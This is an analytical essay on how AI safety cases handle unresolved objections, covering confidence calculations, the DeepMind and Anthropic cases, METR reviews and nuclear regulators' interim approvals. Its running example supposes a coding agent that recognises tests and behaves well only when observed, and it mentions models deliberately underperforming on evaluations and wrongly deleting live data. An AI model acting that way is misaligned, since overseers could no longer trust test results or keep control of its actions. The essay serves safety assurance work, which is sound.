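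They also say that any doubt about whether the subclaims support the claim above them must be investigated and may not be called residual. The objection to the coding agent is probably of this kind, because it is about whether good behaviour in tests supports any conclusion about behaviour at work. If so, the company could not simply accept it, even if management were willing to take the risk.

Hafver and colleagues are even stricter. They would not accept any argument with remaining uncertainties, but they let a developer treat an uncertain claim as an assumption if there are reliable ways to enforce it, or to notice when it stops being true and respond. This may be the more practical test for AI systems. For example, a company that cannot estimate how often an agent will try to delete a live database can still remove the agent's permission to delete it.

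### DeepMind's published defeaters

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case listed 20 defeaters to its logic, ten of which DeepMind had already identified. They concluded that DeepMind had neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also reported that DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future.

DeepMind's expectation partly answers objections about change. One of its defeaters was that people may make the model more capable by building better software around it. A safety case that expires after a few months is less exposed to this objection, though DeepMind would still need a reason to think the improvement will be small in that time.

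Other defeaters already applied on the day DeepMind published. It had compared the model with very few people, and their results were noisy. The stealth tests might not carry over to the sabotage of code or research, because their scenarios were so different. The model might also have recognised the tests or deliberately done badly on them. Limiting the case to a short period doesn't reduce any of these problems, so the reviewers' verdict on them stands. The reviewers suggested specific fixes for 12 of the 20 defeaters, but not for the one about models recognising tests.

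The missing explanation is a more serious fault than the missing numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby accept grades without numbers, and the reviewers declined to quantify how strongly DeepMind's test results supported its claims because they thought the numbers would be highly subjective. If DeepMind wrote the case only as research, it may never have accepted these doubts, which would then just be open objections in a published argument.

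### Who decides, and whether the objector must agree

Whoever wrote the safety case probably also wrote the reply, so they are badly placed to judge it. The objector knows best what the objection meant and will notice if the reply answers something else. But objectors can become attached to their objections, or may have left the company.

That leaves a third party to judge whether the objection has been answered. Hafver and colleagues count the knowledge behind a claim as strong only if the source of the evidence has no conflict of interest, or if another trusted party without one has verified the evidence. They have not yet tested their method on real cases, but this condition is sensible, and a developer's own staff will rarely meet it. They also require the interpretation of the evidence to be uncontroversial, which, taken literally, would let one determined objector keep a claim uncertain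 for ever.

If the two sides cannot agree, Bloomfield and Rushby ask each side to build an argument with evidence, one for the objection and one against it, so that the third party has more than two opinions to assess. They also want assessors to finish by writing a "sentencing statement", in which they judge the system adequately safe or unsafe, or find the case insufficient to decide, and state what evidence could disprove that judgement.

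The third party may well think that an objection is wrong but that the reply to it is poor. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) records this well by rating each major claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the clarity of the information and whether METR agrees. An objection register could do the same, and leave an entry open until the author has written a reply that supports its conclusion.

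The objector should judge only whether the reply addresses the objection they made. If it does not, the author has to try again. If it does and the objector remains unconvinced, the third party decides and the entry records the disagreement. Requiring the objector's agreement would give every objector a veto and give managers a reason to pressure objectors. Before the launch of STS-121, Scolese and O'Connor could leave their objections on record partly because Griffin did not need them to change their minds.

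### False closures

A false closure is an entry marked "answered" when the objection still stands. Many happen because the reply addresses a weaker objection than the one raised. When the reviewer said that the coding agent might recognise tests, a case author replied that the tests resembled real work. That answers a complaint that the tests are unrealistic, but a realistic test can still contain a small cue that lets the agent recognise it. To catch this, the person judging can suppose that the reply is entirely true and ask whether the objection could still be right.

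A promise of later work is another common substitute for an answer. A mild case arose in April 2026, when METR expected Anthropic to correct a statement in Anthropic's February risk report. METR assumed the correction in its updated review, but listed the two issues it had removed and explained why. Readers could see that whether one objection still applied depended on a correction Anthropic had not yet made. An objection register should keep such an entry open until somebody has done the promised work and checked it.

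Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how follow-up questions can close an objection too easily. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because the model had done so well on most of its automated tests of AI research that they no longer helped rule out dangerous ability. Anthropic also thought that measuring the effect on real work could be more efficient, and ultimately more accurate, than building another fixed set of tasks. Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model.

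Five of the 16 respondents first gave answers implying that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic sent direct messages only to those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five "had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold", or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

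These reasons are plausible. The threshold is the ability to fully automate the job, and Anthropic stresses that a model could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks without meeting it. A survey respondent could easily confuse the two. But some of the other eleven might also have misread the question, by assuming a harder threshold than Anthropic intended, or might have changed their minds after a conversation, and nobody asked them. A follow-up limited to the five could only reduce the number who disagreed with the company's conclusion.

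METR rated the selective follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It treated the claim that no participant believed the model met the threshold as a significant issue, because of the missing answer. It was also concerned that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" could mean that everyone thought the chance was 40%, which is too high to rule something out.

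Anthropic called its case that the model had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and prepared the kind of risk report that its policy would have required if it had. Anthropic could easily have avoided the flaw in the survey by putting the same clarifying question to all 16 people, or to the five and a few of the other eleven chosen at random.

### Two replies about the coding agent

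Suppose that in December the invented company's test team replies to the objection. The team found that made-up file names were revealing some tests as tests, so it replaced those names with real ones and reran all the tests. The agent behaved well, and the team asks for the entry to be closed.

The team has done useful work, but its reply has the same fault as the electrician's. It addresses only one way the agent might recognise a test, and not others such as the time of day or the lack of messages from colleagues. An agent that used another cue would have produced the same results, so the claim about behaviour at work is still unsupported. The status can move from "not examined" to "examined without an answer", and the history should record what the team tried.

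In January the head of evaluation offers a different reply. People have read 3,000 tasks picked at random from the trial and found no forbidden action, which meets the criterion the company wrote down in November. The sample provides direct evidence about the agent's work, so the claim no longer has to rest on the tests, but the sample does not refute the suggestion that the agent recognises tests. The authors should redraw that part of the case with the sample as its main support. A third party then asks the reviewer whether the reply addresses the objection before judging the reply.

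The reply is good enough to close the entry only if the company also limits its top claim to the kinds of work in the trial or reads a further sample from other teams. The 3,000 tasks came from a few teams, using version 4 of the model under the monitoring in place at the time. Management wants to extend the agent to everyone, including teams whose work may be quite different. The engineer's remark about the monitoring dashboard also needs its own answer, because the sample may show only how the agent behaves while the dashboard is running.

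The known gap, a rare but serious action, becomes a new entry. Suppose the agent would wrongly delete live data once in 100,000 tasks, and the whole company would give it 20,000 tasks a week. The agent would then make one such deletion every five weeks on average, and the sample would very probably have missed it. If a single deletion could do serious damage, the doubt is significant and nobody may accept it as residual. The company can remove the agent's permission to delete live data, but must then test that the restriction works.

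## How far one open objection should lower confidence

Suppose it is late December at the invented company. The test team has tried and failed to answer the objection about the coding agent, and nobody has finished reading the 3,000 tasks from the trial. A manager asks how much less she should trust the safety case. Specialists disagree even about what kind of answer to give her. Some would tell her only that the case is unfinished, some would count the remaining doubts, and others would calculate a probability.

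### Indefeasibility

The strictest answer uses a standard from the philosophy of knowledge. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, argues that belief in a system's safety should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement.

He illustrates the idea with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but the fact that the clock has stopped defeats that reason. The invented company could be in the same position. Its agent may be safe, but if the agent passed the tests because it recognised them, the results give the company no reason to believe so.

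A doubt does not always undermine a belief. In another standard example, someone sees a man who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he is away and has an identical twin, which seems to defeat the accusation. But she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did take the book. Philosophers therefore amended the standard to rule out only defeaters that cannot themselves be defeated. By this standard, refuted entries in an objection register do not weaken a safety case, however many there are, but the case is unfinished while any entry remains open.

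The indefeasibility standard allows residual doubts. According to *Assurance 2.0*, a case fails it when there may be doubts nobody knows about, or known doubts that nobody has consciously addressed.

Critics say this is unrealistic, since nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. Rushby replies that a developer can turn the worry into a claim that needs evidence. If an argument covers a list of hazards, for example, the developer has to show that the search for hazards was thorough. He also expects developers to dispose of nuisance objections quickly once a case is nearly finished, because they will already have considered most of them.

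That reply suits aircraft software better than AI. Rushby himself says that assurance depends on being able to list the possibilities, and that this is difficult for software produced by machine learning, whose internal structure is opaque. He suggests gathering some of the evidence while the system is running instead of beforehand. Until somebody works out how to do that well, a strict reviewer might never call an AI model's safety case finished, and the manager would then learn very little about this agent from hearing that its case is unfinished.

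Rushby distinguishes serious objections from milder ones without using numbers. Some defeat is "graduated". For example, if the objection is that the company ran too few tests, the tests it did run still count for something, and running more would help. Other defeat is "noetic", his word for a flaw that removes the whole basis of the evidence. For example, tests of a different version of the software from the one in use have no value, however many there are. The objection to the coding agent is close to noetic. If it is right, most of the company's main evidence is irrelevant to how the agent behaves at work.

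### Counting the doubts that remain

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose measuring confidence in a claim by the number of doubts people have eliminated. If someone has identified n reasons to doubt the claim and eliminated i of them, their confidence is i|n, read as "i out of n". The method built on this idea is called eliminative argumentation.

In their example, the claim is that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. An expert review found no ambiguities and the logs showed no user errors, but each piece of evidence is open to doubt. The diagram ends in six specific doubts, and the developers have eliminated four, such as the possibility that the experts reviewed an old design. The remaining two are that the people who tried the keypad may not have been typical users and may not have used it in typical conditions. Confidence in the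 claim is therefore 4|6, meaning that four of the six doubts have been eliminated.

This does not mean the claim is 67% likely to be true. Goodenough and colleagues stress that i|n is "not a fraction" and has little or nothing to do with the probability of the claim. They focus mainly on the remaining doubts, because those show what work is left to do.

The share of objections answered is a poor measure of how strong a safety case is. Suppose the company has answered nine of the ten objections to the coding agent's safety case, and the tenth is the one that threatens the main evidence. A score of 9/10 does not reflect how serious that objection is. The company could also raise its score to 19/20 by thinking of ten trivial objections and answering them, without learning anything about the agent.

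Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traces the problem to a change in the notation's meaning. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used i|n as a rank. In his scheme, each field of research has an agreed list of tests. Each test repeats the earlier ones while varying one more condition, with the most important conditions introduced first. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has more support than one that passes only the third, but nobody can say how much more, and adding or subtracting the ranks is meaningless.

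One of Cohen's examples was Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch trained bees to find sugar on blue cardboard, then varied other things that might have explained their success, such as the shape and smell of the food source. The hypothesis rose in rank each time it survived a new kind of variation, but repeating the original trial could not raise it. Repeating the coding agent's tests has the same limitation, because it would not vary whether the agent can tell that it is in a test.

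Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering and counted every doubt equally. As Graydon points out, a developer who removes the more important of two doubts then gets the same score, 1|2, as one who removes the less important. The score also depends on how finely people divide the doubts. In one of the group's own examples, the same evidence for the same claim gives either 1|2 or 3|4. The group knew about both problems and answered that developers would not pad a case with unimportant doubts, and that one doubt remains under either way of counting. The second answer is fair, but the first is hard to believe of a company under pressure to release a product.

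Graydon recommends renaming the newer measure and studying whether it is valid. It already seems useful as a list of remaining work, and the manager should certainly see which doubts are left. But she cannot tell from the count alone how worried to be about any of them.

### Formal argumentation

Some logicians and computer scientists represent a debate as a network of arguments that attack one another, and use a rule, called a semantics, to decide which arguments to accept. The usual kind of rule is all or nothing. It accepts a claim only if every argument attacking it is defeated, so one objection that nobody has attacked is enough to defeat the claim, however much evidence supports it.

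Rushby describes a program of this sort called Carneades. Roughly, a claim is "in" unless some argument against it is also "in". Carneades can also use less strict standards of proof, by weighting the arguments on each side and adding up the weights. For a safety case, Rushby wants the strict version, in which no argument against the claim is still "in", and this gives the same result as indefeasibility.

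Graded semantics replace the verdict with a strength between 0 and 1. A simple rule gives each argument this strength:

strength = 1 / (1 + the total strength of its attackers)

An argument that nobody attacks has a strength of 1. One unanswered objection lowers a claim's strength to 1/2, and a second lowers it to 1/3. If there is only one objection and the developer answers it with a reply that nobody attacks, the objection's strength falls to 1/2 and the claim's rises to 2/3.

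The rule at least distinguishes one open objection from five. But unless someone adds weights to it, an objection about deleting live data and an objection about a spelling mistake in a log both halve a claim's strength. The claim also never returns to its full strength of 1, even after a conclusive reply. A company that used this rule would weaken its claims every time it recorded an objection, even one it went on to refute, so it would have a reason to record fewer of them.

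### Where the objection lands

An objection to one subclaim can destroy confidence in the claim above it or barely affect it, depending on why that claim has several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby published formulas in December 2025 that show this difference. Confidence here means the subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence.

In their example, a claim rests on three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, so the doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. Suppose an open objection halves confidence in the last subclaim, from 0.8 to 0.4. In the results below, c is confidence and d is doubt.

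| How the subclaims support the claim | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how their doubts are related | 1 − (d1 + d2 + d3), but never below 0 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | c1 × c2 × c3 | 0.612 | 0.306 |
| All are needed, and each depends on the ones before | c1 × (c2 given the first) × (c3 given the first two) | 0.761 | 0.380 |
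| Each covers a separate share of the risk: 50%, 30% and 20% | Average weighted by share | 0.865 | 0.785 |
| Each is an independent line of support for the whole claim | 1 − (d1 × d2 × d3) | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| The lines of support overlap completely | The highest of the three | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the third row, Bloomfield and Rushby give the second subclaim a probability of 0.89 if the first is true, and the last a probability of 0.95 if both of the others are true. The objection halves the 0.95.

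When the claim needs every subclaim, an objection that halves confidence in one of them cuts confidence in the claim by roughly half or more. The 0.15 figure is a lower bound that allows for the subclaims failing on different occasions, so that their doubts add up. With three independent lines of support, the doubt triples but stays under 1%, because the claim loses its support only if all three lines fail.

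Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of using two independent methods to check that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in this, and static analysis gives 90%. Multiplying the remaining doubts, 5% and 10%, gives 0.5%, so the two methods together give 99.5% confidence. An objection to the static analysis alone could not lower confidence much below 95%.

Confidence falls quickly when a claim needs all its parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examined a piece of an argument about misuse of AI for cyberattacks, with only seven components. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole piece required about 99.3% in each component. If an objection reduced one component to 90%, the product of the seven confidences would fall to about 86%.

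The other example is a claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. Monitoring has to detect a novel attack within a day, someone has to update the safety case within five days, and the system has to go offline within another day. The estimated probabilities of these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to about 22%. An objection that halved any one of them would lower the total to about 11%.

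#### Objections that hit several lines at once

The reassuring figure for independent lines depends on the lines failing separately. If the objection applies to all three and halves confidence in each, the formula gives 1 − (0.55 × 0.575 × 0.6), or about 0.81, which still seems fairly high.

But if one objection can damage all three lines, they were probably never independent. Suppose confidence in each line halved because the objection has an even chance of being right and would make every line worthless if it were. Then there is an even chance that all three lines are worthless and an even chance that they keep their combined strength of 0.997, so overall confidence is 0.5 × 0.997, or about 0.50.

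The coding agent's case could easily have this problem. It might list the agent's behaviour in tests, its written reasoning during those tests and its conduct in a simulated office as three lines of support. An agent that recognised when a situation was artificial could look good in all three.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the formula is least reliable when each line is weak. Two lines with 49% confidence each give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) reports an earlier, more pessimistic result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright, who modelled an argument with two lines of support. They found that the second line may add no confidence, and in theory can even reduce it if it casts doubt on something in the first.

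Bloomfield and Rushby put the assumption of independence in a side claim and multiply the final result by confidence in that claim. With 90% confidence that testing and static analysis are diverse, the final result falls from 99.5% to 89.5%. An objection that halved that 90% would lower the result to about 45%. An objection to the assumption behind an argument can therefore lower confidence far more than an objection to one piece of evidence, so whoever sorts the register should look for such objections early.

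The formulas can also reward a company for deleting the subclaim that the objection attacks. The product of the other two is 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765, which is higher than the 0.612 before anyone objected. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this in their earlier paper and point out that the remaining subclaims would no longer guarantee the claim above them, so someone would have to repair the argument and reassess it. A reviewer who sees a confidence figure rise after a deletion should check that someone has done this.

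### Turning confidence into risk

The manager probably cares less about confidence in an argument than about the chance that the agent will do serious harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and past records show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time, the 95% describes the forecaster's reliability. The forecast is a separate statement that could include its own probability.

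To combine the two, Bloomfield and Rushby use a formula that allows for the argument being wrong:

risk = P(sound) × (risk if sound) + P(unsound) × (risk if unsound)

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg popularized the same calculation in their 2010 work on very unlikely catastrophes. When an argument concludes that a risk is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is mistaken is usually far greater, and that chance may account for nearly all of the real risk.

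Suppose the chance of serious harm from the coding agent in the first year is 0.0001 if the safety argument is sound and 0.02 if it is not. Before anyone objects, the company is 95% confident that the argument is sound. The risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.11%. More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is unsound, so the company would gain almost nothing by refining the 0.0001 estimate.

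#### What the objection adds

An open objection is evidence about whether the argument is sound, and Bayes' rule shows how much to revise the 95%. The calculation is easiest with odds. The odds that the argument is unsound start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The company multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if the argument is unsound divided by the probability of seeing it if the argument is sound.

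Suppose that reviewers raise an objection of this kind to 60% of unsound arguments and 50% of sound ones. The ratio is only 1.2, so the odds that the argument is unsound become 1.2 to 19. That is a chance of 1.2/20.2, or 5.9%, and the risk rises from 0.11% to 0.13%.

Suppose that a capable team makes a serious attempt to answer the objection. Such attempts fail for 50% of unsound arguments but only 10% of sound ones, because a sound argument usually has a good answer available. If the attempt fails, that failure has a likelihood ratio of 5, which multiplied by the original 1.2 gives 6. The odds that the argument is unsound are then 6 to 19, a probability of 6/25, or 24%, and the risk is 0.49%.

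If the attempt succeeds instead, the ratio for that result is 0.5/0.9, which multiplied by 1.2 gives about 0.67. The risk falls to 0.08%, lower than before anyone objected. This supports the view that surviving a serious objection justifies some extra confidence, at least when the attempt to answer it could really have failed.

| State of the objection | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the argument is unsound | Risk of serious harm | Risk if an unsound argument means certain harm |
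|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has raised it | None | 5% | 0.11% | 5% |
| Raised but not examined | 1.2 | 5.9% | 0.13% | 6% |
| Still open after a serious attempt to answer it | 6 | 24% | 0.49% | 24% |
| Refuted | 0.67 | 3.4% | 0.08% | 3.4% |

The figure in the second row is low mainly because nobody has learned anything about the objection yet, so it doesn't show that an unexamined objection hardly matters. With these numbers, an examination has about a one in eight chance of leaving the objection open, which would almost quadruple the risk. The manager can find out which row the company is in only by having somebody examine the objection.

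The quality of an attempt to answer an objection matters as much as its outcome. Suppose a rushed team would fail to answer the objection 90% of the time if the safety argument were unsound and 80% of the time if it were sound. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so the team's failure should lower confidence very little.

#### The numbers most likely to be wrong

All these inputs are invented, and a real company would have trouble estimating them. After a few years, it could get rough likelihood ratios from its own register by comparing how often objections of a given type turned out to be right. Accident reports can't provide these ratios because they leave out most objections that weren't followed by an accident.

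The least certain input is probably the chance of harm if the argument is unsound. The company chose 0.02 before it knew what was wrong with the argument. An agent that behaves well only in tests may be much more dangerous than an agent whose safety case has some other flaw. If the right figure were 0.2, the risk with the objection open would be about 4.8% instead of 0.49%. The severity recorded in the register should therefore affect the estimated chance of harm, while the state of the investigation affects the likelihood ratio.

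Someone who does not trust any estimate of harm can use a worst-case bound that Peter Bishop and colleagues worked out in 2011. If a person has doubt x that the chance of failure is at most y, the chance of failure is no higher than x + y − xy. The bound assumes that the system is certain to fail if the doubt is justified. For the coding agent before the objection, x is 0.05 and y is 0.0001, so the bound is about 5%. With the objection still open after a serious attempt to answer it, the bound is about 24%, as the last column of the table shows.

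The bound is safe but very demanding. To show that the risk is below 0.1%, the company would need more than 99.9% confidence in its argument, and nobody has that for an AI agent. The bound can still help a company choose what to claim. If the company is 90% confident that the chance of harm is at most 0.0001, the bound is about 10%. If it is instead 99% confident in a weaker claim, that the chance is at most 0.001, the bound falls to about 1.1%. *Assurance 2.0* suggests this kind of trade, making a less ambitious claim with more confidence.

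Experience can also rule out the worst case, because a system that was certain to fail would soon have done so. Rushby reports a result by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo that if someone is more than 90% confident that a system has no faults, a run of use without failures supports a prediction for roughly ten times as much future use, even on pessimistic assumptions. If the company's 95% were confidence that its system has no faults, 3,000 tasks without a failure would support a prediction about the next 30,000, which the whole company would complete in a week and a half.

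A serious attempt to answer the objection has left it open, so confidence is 76%, which is too low for that result to apply. The prediction also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones and that people would notice a failure. The objection to the agent gives no reason to accept either assumption for teams outside the trial.

### Graydon and Holloway's critique

Such figures may look more meaningful than they are. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA studied 12 proposed methods for putting numbers on confidence in safety arguments. They slightly altered the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these counterexamples and defend their own formulas against them.

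If confidence in a claim is calculated by averaging confidence in its subclaims, one very weak subclaim may barely lower the result. With 19 subclaims at 95% confidence and one at 5%, the average is 90.5%, even though the weak subclaim might be that the brakes work.

Average confidence also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. Two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims and gives each of them 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the evidence is the same.

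In a third example, a system is safe if its developers have dealt with every hazard on a list. Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that the list was complete. At 99.9%, one published method gave about 90% confidence that the system was safe. At 0.01%, when the list was almost certainly incomplete, it still gave about 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods combine two tasks, judging whether an argument is sound and measuring how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, people judge soundness first. They would never accept a subclaim as true with 5% confidence in it, so the argument would fail before anybody calculated an average. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that if a test campaign is split into tenths, each tenth deserves less confidence than the whole, so an honest assessor would not give every piece 95%. Their own formula handles the incomplete list by multiplying by confidence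 in the side claim, which gives about 90% when that confidence is 99.9% and 0.009% when it is 0.01%.

The reply works well against the extreme cases. It is less convincing for a subclaim that people accept as true with too little evidence, because the weighted average can still hide it. Bloomfield and Rushby are right that the individual figures will expose such a subclaim, provided someone checks them. Their answer about splitting relies on assessors adjusting their estimates sensibly, which is what a sceptic doubts. They have also not tested whether people who use the formulas make better predictions about real systems than people who do not.

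*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* says that the absolute values "carry little significance" and that the purpose is to compare arguments, or parts of one argument. The invented risk figures for the coding agent are best read the same way. The 0.49% figure isn't reliable, but a failed attempt at an answer would matter far more than an unexamined doubt for a wide range of inputs.

Refusing to use numbers also causes problems. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood "fair chance" differently. They also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers trusted numerical risk estimates that left out much of what was unknown. A company should therefore define the words it uses to express confidence and state what any numerical estimates leave out.

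### Whether an open case should get a number at all

Bloomfield and Rushby would not yet calculate confidence in the coding agent's case. They require people to resolve every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, and to judge the argument sound, before anyone assigns a probability. Under their rules the top claim is unsupported, and the manager would get no confidence figure until the company had dealt with the objection.

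With a figure, people can easily weigh the objection against everything else and carry on. If a board saw that an unexamined objection had raised the risk from 0.11% to 0.13%, it might never ask anybody to look into it. The word "unsupported" is harder to ignore, and a developer cannot improve it by adjusting an estimate.

The two authors were more flexible in 2020, when *Assurance 2.0* suggested giving rough, exaggerated confidence figures to the parts of an incomplete case, and lowering them for subclaims that had undefeated defeaters or that nobody had challenged. These figures were meant to show developers where to direct their attention, so the suggestion does not conflict with withholding a final figure, but it does show that numbers can be useful while objections are open.

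Giving no number is a problem because someone may have to make a decision anyway. A manager who lets the trial continue while the company investigates is acting as though the risk is tolerable, even if she has written down no estimate. If nobody gives her one, she will probably use her own guess, and other people will not be able to criticise its assumptions. An unsupported claim can also be very likely or very unlikely to be true, and the two cases call for different precautions.

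It seems best to keep the judgement about the argument separate from the estimate of risk. The safety case should state that its top claim is unsupported and give no confidence figure. A separate note can then estimate the risk under several stated assumptions. For the coding agent, the note would put the risk at 0.49% with the original inputs, 4.8% if an unsound argument makes harm ten times as likely as the company assumed, and 24% in the worst case. A manager who sees such a wide range is unlikely to mistake it for a measurement, and she can see that the company most needs to learn how much harm the agent could do if the objection is right.

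Calculations like these can also help a company decide which objection to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes ranking open defeaters by their effect on confidence in the top claim, their effect on the soundness of the argument, the probability that they are right and the effort needed to resolve them. Suppose the company has two open objections, either of which would raise the risk to 0.49% if a serious attempt to answer it failed. If investigating one would take 250 hours of reading and the other an afternoon with the version records, the company should check the records first. It should still start the reading that week, because the decision in January depends on it.

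## How regulators approve systems with matters unresolved

Regulators of dangerous technology often have to act before every objection has an answer. The British and American nuclear regulators have both approved reactor designs while listing the unsettled questions in the approval. The American regulator and NASA also have formal procedures for employees who think their organisation is making a mistake.

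### From query to issue in British reactor assessments

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear safety in Great Britain. A company that wants to sell a reactor there can ask for a generic design assessment, in which ONR examines the design separately from any application to build it on a particular site. The assessment is voluntary and has three steps, which take about 12, 12 and 24 months, according to ONR's *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024). The company submits a safety case and pays ONR's costs. Before each step, the company must review its own readiness through an internal challenge process, and ONR then decides whether to continue.

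ONR's assessors raise questions at three levels. A regulatory query is a request for clarification or more information and does not imply a fault. A regulatory observation means the assessors have found a potential shortfall, and the company must do new work to resolve it. A regulatory issue is a serious shortfall that could prevent approval. If the company answers a query badly, the assessors can turn the query into an observation or an issue. They can also start at a higher level if the matter is significant enough.

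For each observation or issue, the company submits a resolution plan describing the work it will do and how long that should take. In September 2020, for example, ONR used an observation to ask the developers of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese-designed reactor, to show that their chosen method of storing spent fuel kept risks "as low as reasonably practicable", the British legal standard. ONR's *Selected Spent Fuel Interim Storage Technology ALARP Demonstration* (2020) gave them three weeks to acknowledge the observation and a little over five weeks to agree a plan. The form has a reference number, a lead technical topic, six related topics and a link to an earlier observation, so a newcomer could trace the dispute.

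At the end of the assessment, ONR classifies unresolved matters that it considers significant but resolvable as "GDA issues", and it will not consider allowing safety-related construction until they are resolved. It records an "assessment finding" where the case is good enough for now but will need more evidence later, which may depend on the site, the operator's choices, or tests on a partly built plant. The future operator must address these findings.

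If the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is largely satisfied with a reactor design but Generic Design Assessment (GDA) issues remain, it can grant an interim design acceptance confirmation, provided the company has a credible plan, with a timescale, for resolving each issue. ONR is then accepting a forecast that the company can answer the objections. It has not judged the risks tolerable, so the issues are still open objections rather than residual doubts. If ONR finds a significant and unacceptable shortfall, it does not grant any confirmation.

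### The interim acceptances of December 2011

On 14 December 2011, after nearly four and a half years of assessment, ONR granted interim acceptance to two reactors, the EPR from the French companies EDF and AREVA and the AP1000 from the American company Westinghouse. ONR's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) lists 31 issues by name and number, and the *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (2011) lists 51.

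Many of the issues concerned physical dangers, such as flooding inside the plant, dropped loads, and the AP1000's new kind of steel and concrete wall. Others concerned the safety case itself. One EPR issue was titled "Claims, Arguments, Evidence Trail", and another was that EDF and AREVA had not adequately supported the safety claims that relied on human action. It makes sense to keep both kinds on one list, because a regulator cannot judge a danger from a case that fails to connect its claims to its evidence. Both companies also had to consider the lessons of the Fukushima accident, which had happened that March.

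Interim acceptance was valid for ten years, but ONR's *Report by the Office for Nuclear Regulation on the Generic Design Assessment* (2011) explains that it did not in itself permit any additional construction. ONR intended to refuse consent for safety-related construction of the nuclear island, the part of the plant containing the reactor, until the companies had resolved the issues and received final acceptance. Other work could continue, including the preparation already begun under local planning permission at Hinkley Point C, the planned site of the first British EPR.

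The arrangement was partly a way of coping with a deadline. According to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011), the assessments were due to finish in mid-2011, mainly for reasons of national energy security. About halfway through, it became clear that some technical issues would have to wait. ONR gave the companies a milestone they could announce, but it kept 82 issues open and withheld the consent they needed, when it could have relieved the pressure by calling the remaining issues minor.

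EDF and AREVA began work immediately. ONR published letters as it closed the issues, and late in the process it closed twelve more, bringing the total to 30 (*Twelve more issues closed on UK EPR reactor design*, 2012). The last issue required a consolidated final submission. It was sensible to leave this until last, because 30 separate replies can make a safety case impossible to read as a whole. ONR closed the issue on 7 December 2012 (*Last issue with UK EPR reactor confirmed as closed*, 2012), just under a year after the interim acceptance, and final acceptance followed six days later. A rush of closures at the end of any process is a reason to examine the replies more carefully, and outsiders could start with the published letters.

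The AP1000 took much longer. World Nuclear News' *Update issued on UK GDA progress* reported that Westinghouse asked for a pause and said it would not address the issues until it had secured funding. By mid-2011 the regulators had charged each applicant about £24.5 million. ONR's *AP1000 design acceptance confirmation* records that the assessment resumed in 2014, and that Westinghouse submitted more safety documents and proposed design changes. ONR granted final acceptance in March 2017, more than five years after the interim one. Westinghouse's pause seems to account for most of the difference in time between the two reactors. Westinghouse gained nothing by leaving the issues unanswered, because the condition on construction remained in force throughout.

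### What NuScale's certificate left out

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled open questions differently when it certified a small reactor designed by NuScale Power. An American design certification is a rule under which the NRC treats the matters it has resolved as settled when a company later applies to build the reactor. In *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), the NRC certified the design but named three issues it had not resolved. Any company applying to build and operate the reactor has to supply the missing information.

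One issue is that NuScale had calculated radiation doses as though a shield wall were solid, when large pipes and ventilation ducts pass through it. Another is that a system that monitors gas after an accident might leak outside the containment, and somebody might have to close a valve by hand where nobody had worked out the radiation dose.

The remaining issue concerns the steam generators, in which water boils inside coiled tubes. The flow in the tubes can surge and even reverse, a problem called density wave oscillation. NuScale put a flow restrictor at the inlet of each tube. In an early revision of its application, NuScale stated that the restrictor "precludes density wave oscillations". In the next revision it claimed only that the restrictor would reduce oscillations to acceptable limits, and in a later one that it would reduce the potential for them.

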